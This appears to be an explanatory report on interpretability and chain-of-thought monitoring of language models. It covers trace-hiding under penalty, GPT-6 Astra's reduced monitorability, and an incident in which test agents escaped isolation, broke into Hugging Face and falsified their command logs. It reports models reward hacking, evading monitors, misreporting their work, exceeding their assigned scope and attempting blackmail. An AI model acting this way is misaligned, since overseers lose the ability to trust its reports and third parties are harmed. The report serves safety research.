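In another example, Haiku wrote its steps before the answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and Haiku could not calculate the cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, and 0.8 times 5 is 4.

The written trace starts with the cosine and derives the answer from it. The graph showed that the network worked in the opposite direction, using the suggested answer of 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to get 0.8 for the cosine. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the research, compares this to writing a rhyme, where the model chooses the last word of a line first and then finds a way to reach it.

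Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's output away from 0.8. When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, Haiku's working consistently ended at the suggested number. For comparison, they used a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Haiku finding the square root of 64, and Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

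An outsider can vary the suggestion without access to the network. If a suggestion of 3 produced a cosine of 0.6, they could guess that the model was working backwards. The internal evidence makes that guess much more convincing by showing where the 0.8 came from. Checking the arithmetic might not have raised suspicion, since the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 could look like a rounded result.

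When the prompt did not suggest an answer, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out one that their method had missed. For example, the model might have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

The researchers also could not explain why Haiku used the suggestion. The answer depends on attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, and their method takes the attention pattern as given. They chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor reading thousands of tokens from a newer reasoning model may have no such guess, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a long trace.

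### Internal activity that a model can put into words

A trace can contain only what the model can express. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal activity that a model can express, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At each layer, the network represents each position in the text as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers calculated how a small change to *h* would alter the corresponding numbers in the final layer, at that position and later ones. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

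*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

The network already has a matrix, *W*, that converts its final-layer numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Using *J*, the researchers could apply the same conversion to an earlier layer:

scores = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*)

Here, norm is the network's usual rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activity tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates what a model could say in a range of situations from what it is about to say in one. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. They use the term J-space for the part of the activity that a small set of these word patterns can account for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that the J-space consists of activity inside the network, so it is not a written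 chain of thought.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken step like this, swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

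One swap could also change the answers to several questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But this was one of their better cases. In 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first only 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled the strength of the swap.

To test whether the J-space mattered more than other activity, the researchers split each model's internal pattern for an unspoken step into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as expected in 28% of prompts, and in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space part at its original values.

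### How much could a trace contain?

Some information affects a model's output without passing through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about it.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
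| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. After the swap, the model would identify the passage as French but continue it in Spanish. The researchers created this mismatch artificially, but it shows that a model's statement about a passage's language can differ from the information guiding its writing.

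In a test of line lengths, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage and broke the lines at about the right width while no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65, but not where the model broke its lines. A model could therefore state the correct count in a trace when asked, even though that count does not control its line breaks.

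As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. A trace could list all three numbers without revealing how the network got from 4 + 17 to 21. It might have combined an estimate of the sum with its last digit, as Haiku did. Swaps of number words were among the least successful, perhaps because the network handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because the lens's patterns for them don't match the ones the network uses.

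In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues link Haiku's explanation of how it did addition to limits on what the J-space makes available for report, but they say this link needs more evidence. Anthropic invited the commentary, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. The replication is useful because Gurnee and colleagues studied their own company's models.

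The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the network's activity. Variance measures the size of the activity, not its importance, so this figure isn't a limit on how much of a model's reasoning a trace could report. Much of the remaining activity concerns grammar and other bookkeeping that an auditor wouldn't need. The J-space also shows what a model could put into words, not what it will write. In hint experiments, many traces omitted influences that the model could easily have named.

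Some evidence suggests that written steps replace internal ones. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active J-space patterns at each position, Sonnet 4.5's performance on GSM8K, a set of math problems, held up substantially better if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They take this to mean that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. The comparison isn't quite even, because they didn't suppress the patterns for words the model was about to write, which are often intermediate results when it shows its working. But the finding fits METR's result that models reveal more when they need the trace to solve a problem. Newer models that write shorter reasoning may be doing more of these steps internally.

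In another experiment, a trace seems to have reflected a real influence on the model's behavior. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut the assistant down. The model identified the scenario as a test in its written reasoning in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the J-space patterns for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake" and "fictional". After that, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

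This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, as many of the traces implied, although removing so many patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model had written anything, so the same recognition may also have influenced some of the 29% of runs whose reasoning never mentioned a test. If so, a monitor reading only those traces would have missed it.

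### Why an internal account needs checking too

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the network was doing. The replacement model doesn't reproduce Haiku's activity exactly, so each graph includes error nodes, which account for the difference but which nobody can interpret. The researchers also group and label features by hand, and another team might do so differently.

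Changing a feature in the original network is a better test than reading a graph, but the evidence can be weaker than it seems. The technique holds part of the network at the altered values, so some of the internal effects are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output. If changing a feature has the predicted effect, that shows the feature mattered, but other paths may have contributed too, as the direct path from Dallas to Austin did.

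They also warn that their method would be very likely to miss important safety-relevant computation, so finding nothing wrong is only slight evidence that a model is safe. Failing to find the mechanism that a trace describes also does not prove the trace false, as with Li and colleagues' hinted answers.

The Jacobian lens produces words, which are easier to read than a graph but easy to overinterpret. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit. Gurnee and colleagues think this probably reflects an intention to make the false numbers look plausible. The word could also be a description of the numbers, and one word isn't enough evidence to tell which interpretation is right.

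The researchers acknowledge that the lens gives a list of concepts but does not show how they relate. The list "spider", "legs" and "eight" might come from a correct inference or from three loosely associated ideas. The basic method also covers only concepts that can be named by one token in the vocabulary, and the researchers could not make sense of some of its readings.

The lens could also miss behaviour that training has made routine. Sonnet 4.5 continued the Spanish passage correctly without relying on the representation of "Spanish" in its J-space, and a model that had practised a harmful behaviour often enough might also carry it out without relying on the J-space. Both the trace and the lens might then show no sign of the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misaligned model.

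## Monitoring by reasoning trace, from 2025 to GPT-6 Astra

Tracing a single answer through a network takes researchers a lot of work, so a developer supervising thousands of jobs needs a quicker method. One option is to have a second model read the reasoning traces. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and other researchers at OpenAI showed that this can catch cheating, but that punishing the monitored model for what it writes in its traces can make the method stop working.

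### Penalising suspicious thoughts

The experiment used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model sometimes earned its reward without doing the work, and a monitor that could read its traces was better at catching this than one that saw only its actions. Models that misbehave often write down what they are doing in their traces, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example.

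Baker's team then lowered the reward whenever the monitor found a suspicious thought. The model learned to leave such thoughts out of its traces and kept cheating.

A reward calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes the tests one time in ten, cheating always passes them, and a pass earns 1 point. The developer then subtracts 1 point whenever the monitor flags the trace.

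| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, cheating earns the same reward whether or not the model writes down its plan. The penalty takes away everything the model gained by cheating if the plan appears in the trace. Traces vary between attempts, so some cheating attempts happen to have vaguer traces and keep their reward. Training makes those attempts more likely, and over many rounds the plan disappears from the text. Honest work never becomes the best option because the penalty applies only to describing the cheating.

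The developer is then worse off, because the monitor flags fewer traces, which looks like progress, but can no longer find the cheating that remains. The penalty would work better if the model could cheat only by planning it in writing, because it would then have to give up either the cheating or the reward.

### Why hard tasks may force reasoning into text

A central question in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper, is whether a model needs to write its plans down. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They call trace monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity.

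Their main safety argument is based on the limit on how many serial steps a network can perform without a trace. In a transformer, the design used in nearly all leading language models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a later layer's result can return to the first layer only as a written token. If a network could do at most 100 serial steps in one pass, a plan that needed 300 would have to be passed through written text at least twice.

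A model that needs a long plan to sabotage a project has to put some of that plan in its trace. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand the trace, because models learn to write from human language and tend to use words in their usual senses.

The argument doesn't guarantee that the text will be revealing. The 300-step plan could pass through the text twice using only two tokens, and those tokens need not be the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues accept that a trace could contain only innocent reasoning while the rest stays inside the network. They also leave open whether the worst harms require much reasoning. They think sabotage and a model secretly copying itself to another computer probably do, but a model already trusted with important systems might do serious damage in one simple step.

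Models also write down reasoning they could have done silently, and a monitor can use this tendency. However, the hint experiments mostly tested this tendency and showed that it is unreliable.

Korbak and colleagues describe several developments that could make traces less useful:

- Reinforcement learning that scores only results gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in readable English, so much more of it could cause the language to drift.
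- A developer might reward traces for being short, tidy or inoffensive, and so repeat the mistake in the March experiment.
- Training the answers can change the traces by accident, because the same network writes both.
- New designs might let a model reason at length in internal numbers and never convert the intermediate steps into words.

Accidental pressure can also come from the monitor. If a developer repeatedly uses it to find flaws in the training tasks, fixes them and trains a new model, each round removes the kinds of cheating the monitor noticed. After many rounds, the remaining cheating will tend to be the kind it misses, even if the developer never penalises a trace.

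Showing traces to users would let outsiders report problems, but Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend it. They worry that developers would then be pressured to train the traces to look safe, a step missing from OpenAI's original argument for hiding them.

They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. But they would also let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability if the model behaved much better.

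### OpenAI's tests of December 2025

Developers had few ways to make such measurements until OpenAI introduced 13 tests in December 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives an overview, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, explains the method in detail. There are three kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Example | What the monitor has to detect |
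|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A medical case with or without the patient's own guess at the diagnosis | Whether the guess influenced the model's answer |
| Process | A physics problem about a decaying particle, with three known ways to solve it | Whether the trace follows one of those ways |
| Outcome-property | A coding task that is impossible to complete honestly | Whether the model cheated to make the tests pass |

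The score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags 80% of the runs in which a model cheated and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

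Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If a model cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but has a g-mean² of 0. Researchers can also use g-mean² to compare models that cheat at different rates. But it doesn't measure how often a flag is correct. In the example above, the monitor that scored 0.72 would flag 8 of the 10 cheating runs and 99 runs without cheating, so only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

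Intervention tests, like the hint experiments, have to allow for answers that match the hint by chance. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the hinted answers, so a monitor that flags 71% of them gets a full score for sensitivity. This threshold is generous because the model in the example actually follows the hint in 94% of the hinted answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of those cases and still get a full score.

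When an intervention hardly changes a model's answers, the score is mostly noise. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score to study reinforcement learning, therefore includes only cases where the intervention changed the output at least 5% of the time.

The process tests have no reliable negative cases, because a model can use the right theorem and still get the wrong answer because of an arithmetic error. Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1 for these tests, so a monitor that always reported a valid method would get a perfect score. They checked for this behavior separately with hand-made examples.

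### Trace length, model size and reinforcement learning

Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A monitor that saw only the traces did much better than one that saw only the actions and final answers, and a monitor that saw everything usually did best. OpenAI considered most of the models fairly monitorable, but they did very badly on Scruples. In this test, a model judges whether the person telling a story behaved badly, and the monitor has to detect whether the model was trying to please the user.

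Some of the other failures support the argument about hard tasks. In one set of tests, the model lacked a tool or information it needed and falsely claimed to have done the job. That lie takes no planning, and Guan and colleagues found cases where the monitor had no evidence of it.

To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of about 100. A small model that reasoned for longer could come close to the ability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the small model this way takes more computing and slightly lowers performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was well off the trend.

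The results for reinforcement learning were reassuring at the time. OpenAI measured monitorability during two of its large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early in both and then stayed mostly steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely followed the length of the traces. Guan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at that scale, but stressed that they had studied only two runs.

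They also deliberately trained models to produce bad traces, to check whether the tests would detect them. One run rewarded traces that made the model's later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, at first because the traces got much shorter. Eventually, some consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". Another run penalised three topics in the traces, including cheating on rewards. This had a small effect, which showed up in only one of the 13 tests. Narrow pressure on traces may therefore do limited damage, but that damage would be easy to miss with fewer tests.

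Monitoring also improved when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with the original trace still in its input. It improved more when the monitor could read the new trace the model wrote before replying than when it could read only the reply, so the models apparently revealed more in their reasoning than they would tell a user.

All the monitors were OpenAI models, which might have made OpenAI's traces look easier to read than other companies'. Guan and colleagues also had to leave out the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and the Claude 4 models, because those provide only summaries of their traces. Providing only summaries protects the traces from copying, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing them.

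OpenAI later released test data and code so that other developers could report results, and added scores to the system cards of older models. At least one other developer has used the tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, which was chosen partly because it exposes its full chain of thought. The report finds that the two models match on the process tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

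Nine months after OpenAI published its tests, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability on them. A monitor reading only the traces did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. A monitor that also saw the model's actions did worse on Astra too.

Shorter traces caused most of the decline. At the same reasoning setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared traces of similar length. This explanation doesn't help a monitor much, since the monitor has to work with the traces that the model actually writes.

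Length didn't explain everything. The patient's guess changed Astra's diagnoses, but even Astra's longer traces tended to give seemingly independent medical reasons. Its final answers, however, mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. In Young's hint experiments, the trace usually contained more signs of the hint than the answer did, but for Astra on the patient-guess test, an auditor would benefit from reading both.

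When cheating on the impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as a normal way to organise code. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Astra is more likely to conceal its methods intentionally, which is a stronger claim than these tests support.

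AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility separately from coverage, which is how much of the necessary reasoning a trace includes. Astra's reasoning seems somewhat worse than Sol's on both measures. AISI also reported that summaries were missing for up to 80% of the reasoning in some long cybersecurity tests, which is a serious problem for outsiders who can monitor only the summaries.

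The table gives three of the published comparisons.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about how to write them | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Difficulty of math problems solved half the time without a trace, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Runs with falsified data in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |

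The first row measures what OpenAI calls controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what to write in its reasoning trace. The instructions are harmless, such as avoiding a certain word or alternating capital and small letters, but a model that can follow them might also be able to keep other things out of its trace. Earlier models were bad at following them. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noticed the mistake and used it four more times.

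The second row comes from AISI and bears on the argument about hard tasks. Astra can do tasks without a written trace that used to require one, so more kinds of misbehaviour could in principle leave no text. The increase is more than eightfold, but AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult problem inside ordinary text about something else. When a task required a trace, a monitor that read the trace and the actions could still detect the reasoning. The position paper's main argument therefore seems to hold for Astra, though it applies to fewer tasks than it did for Sol.

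When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model succeeded more often than Sol had. OpenAI emphasises that its findings come largely from tests of this kind. This is a weak defence, because Astra also scored lower on the standard tests, where nobody had tried to make it evade anything.

### Fewer violations, or fewer visible ones?

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Gonzales (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Astra* that a model can become better behaved while also becoming harder to monitor.

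They are hard to separate in practice, though, because the flags come from monitoring, and OpenAI's production monitor reads traces as well as actions. If a similar monitor raised the flags in the simulation, Astra might have received fewer flags partly because its traces revealed less.

The third row of the table is better evidence, since researchers can check for falsified data without reading a trace. Those figures come from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol, and vaguer reasoning can't explain such a large drop. But in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

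### What caused the decline?

Before the launch, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra partly with a technique that makes the model more capable but hides more of its reasoning. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" but gave no details.

The system card addresses two possible causes, but only for the increase in controllability. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of traces was involved and "quite confident" that changes to the model's design were not responsible. It doesn't make the same claim about Astra's ability to solve harder problems without a trace, which a new design would be most likely to affect. OpenAI found that this ability and controllability rose together.

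Reinforcement learning may have contributed. In the study The Decoder describes, it reduced controllability more than tenfold. Astra's controllability instead increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why. Evidently, reassuring results from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's next major version, released in November 2026, continued the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring "in some tests". The quoted summary gives no figures, so the size of the change is unclear.

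This time, OpenAI could not cite a matching improvement in behaviour. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

It also uses 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on a set of professional tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If much of that reduction comes from shorter traces, monitors have less to read.

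### How far to rely on traces

Some argue that developers should keep traces free of training pressure. OpenAI largely follows this policy. Automated graders score the model's work during reinforcement learning, but Guan and colleagues state that OpenAI applies no direct pressure to the style or content of the trace. A model should therefore not lose reward for writing "let's hack" in its trace.

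Guan and colleagues call this boundary "porous". Pressure on the answer can also affect the trace, and limits on length encourage a model to compress its reasoning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method also includes one round of training that does select traces for their content. This helps explain why OpenAI could claim in 2024 both that it had put its safety policies into o1's reasoning and that it needed to leave the reasoning alone.

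The March experiment is a strong argument for the policy, but Astra's monitorability fell even though OpenAI says it applied no significant direct pressure. If that is right, the policy isn't enough. The policy may also rule out a way to improve models, since Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising a model's reasoning could make it behave much better.

Another view is that trace monitoring is one layer of protection among several. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists it alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review. An extra layer helps less if it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose a trace monitor misses 30% of harmful actions and an action monitor misses 40%. If their failures are unrelated, only 12% of harmful actions get past both, but if both monitors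 miss the same subtle cases, as many as 30% could.

The other layers are of little use against some kinds of misbehaviour. A model that deliberately does badly on a test produces the same wrong answers as one that can't do better, so a monitor needs to see some of the reasoning to tell them apart. Traces can also change how an auditor interprets a visible action. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. Its traces often discussed the limits of the assignment, so the model is unlikely to have overlooked them.

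The most sceptical position is that developers should stop relying on traces. thezvi expects OpenAI's trace monitoring to have little value soon "where it matters", though he accepts that monitors reading both traces and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. His argument is strongest for a capable model trying to avoid detection, and weaker for ordinary cheating during training, where a model may have no reason to hide anything and reading a trace takes little effort.

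OpenAI has moved some way towards his position. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading traces, and the company is looking at monitors that read the network's internal activity instead. In the system card, it promised not to accept further declines in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit was, and when it released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks later, outsiders could not judge how close that model had come to it.

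## Reading hidden reasoning after the Hugging Face break-in

Reasoning traces can also serve as evidence after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters stored inside, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, or running copies of the models, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and the internet. Many found a way to exchange messages and get online anyway, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face.

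OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, read the agents' raw traces. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

### What the investigators could read

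They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. Many were millions of tokens long. They also had a copy of the agents' main message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were ordinary messages.

OpenAI had chosen the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When it later sampled messages about the attack, it could trace only about a quarter to agents in that batch. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first batch. To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more, which is good evidence that they now had nearly all the relevant agents.

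The larger set changed the findings. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit to OpenAI that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions.

Three people could not read all this in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It searched every transcript for particular behaviours and selected passages for the investigators to check. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive.

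Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

### Did the agents want the answers or the scorer?

Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw offers no way to reach the flag. The agents soon worked out how to generate valid flags without breaking in. But they believed another model would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to fool this imagined check, and many hoped data at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

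To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had Sol label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
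| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly as many agents were looking for solutions or transcripts, so these counts don't show that the scorer mattered most. Sol also picked a main motive for each agent, which is stronger evidence. It chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. But the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they considered the two motives hard to separate. An agent that wants the transcript of a successful attempt may hope to copy the solution or to see what the scorer accepts. The sample also covers only one hour, so it provides little evidence about the agents that started the attack.

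Some evidence for the investigators' view doesn't depend on reading traces. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents using the board probably had no legitimate solution to steal, whereas a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. Agents also posted messages about how strict the scorer was.

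OpenAI, which had access to at least as many traces as the investigators, described the motive differently, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The accounts are compatible if many agents had both motives, as the labels suggest, but they show that people can read the same traces and disagree about the main motive. The investigators' account explains more of what the agents did, though their claim about which motive came first rests largely on labels that nobody had checked in detail.

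### What the traces added

The message board alone shows that the agents cooperated. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including assignments and requests for help. Hugging Face's records and the agents' logged actions show that the break-in took place. The figure of 700 participants comes from Sol's search of the transcripts, which contain both reasoning and actions.

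The traces are the main evidence that agents knew they were going beyond their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A log of their actions would look much the same if they had believed that Hugging Face was part of the exercise.

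One agent refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious. Without the trace, nobody could have known whether it had refused or had never thought of joining.

The investigators' negative findings are weaker. Sol found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. Logged actions can help confirm that no agent alerted a human, but only the traces could show whether an agent had considered it, and the agent may not have written that thought down. The finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people has the same problem. An early search for deception also missed the falsified records, so Sol may have missed other things in the text.

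Because agents had falsified those records, a model's own account could be more trustworthy than the log, the reverse of the usual advice. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had tampered with the system that ran their commands. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Its reasoning showed that this was a deliberate test and that the agent was pleased with the result. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot.

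By contrast, they found no agent planning to falsify its reasoning, even though a scorer reading the full transcript would have seen the reasoning too. They suggest that OpenAI's policy of not training on traces may have taught the models that scorers ignore traces. This is a guess, but if it is right, the policy helped preserve evidence of tampering, which is a good argument for it.

OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had seen affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That seems to conflict with the 96 transcripts containing false outputs. OpenAI may have meant that the logs correctly recorded whatever the system returned, but such logs can still mislead someone checking which command ran.

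### What an outsider could have concluded

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face knew from its own evidence that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose agent it was. After OpenAI came forward, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

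These conclusions were reasonable. The agents did take private test data, and 89 of the 100 in the sample were interested in solutions or transcripts. But an outsider had little reason to suspect that the agents were trying to fool an imaginary scorer. The message board would have revealed much of this without any traces, so it might have been the more useful record to publish for understanding the agents' motives. It would have been less useful for showing what individual agents knew or why one of them refused.

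Extraction could not have filled the gap. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model, which the public could not use and which OpenAI locked away after the incident. Even the investigators could not question it. An outsider could ask GPT-5.6 Sol why it might attack Hugging Face, but a new copy would not remember the attack and could only offer a plausible explanation.

### Access on the developer's terms

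Outside evaluators can read the raw traces of a closed model only if the developer lets them. In this case, OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, requested data instead of searching its systems, and spoke to nine of its researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

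Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. Readers can't check the paraphrases, and some include the investigators' guesses about unclear wording. Wijk and colleagues say they note any other removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some decisions about the report.

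The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had developed during training. OpenAI studied this itself by reviewing millions of past runs. It found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that some of these attempts had earned rewards. METR wanted independent investigators to examine such causes and test whether the developer's fixes address them. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that this could take weeks or months.

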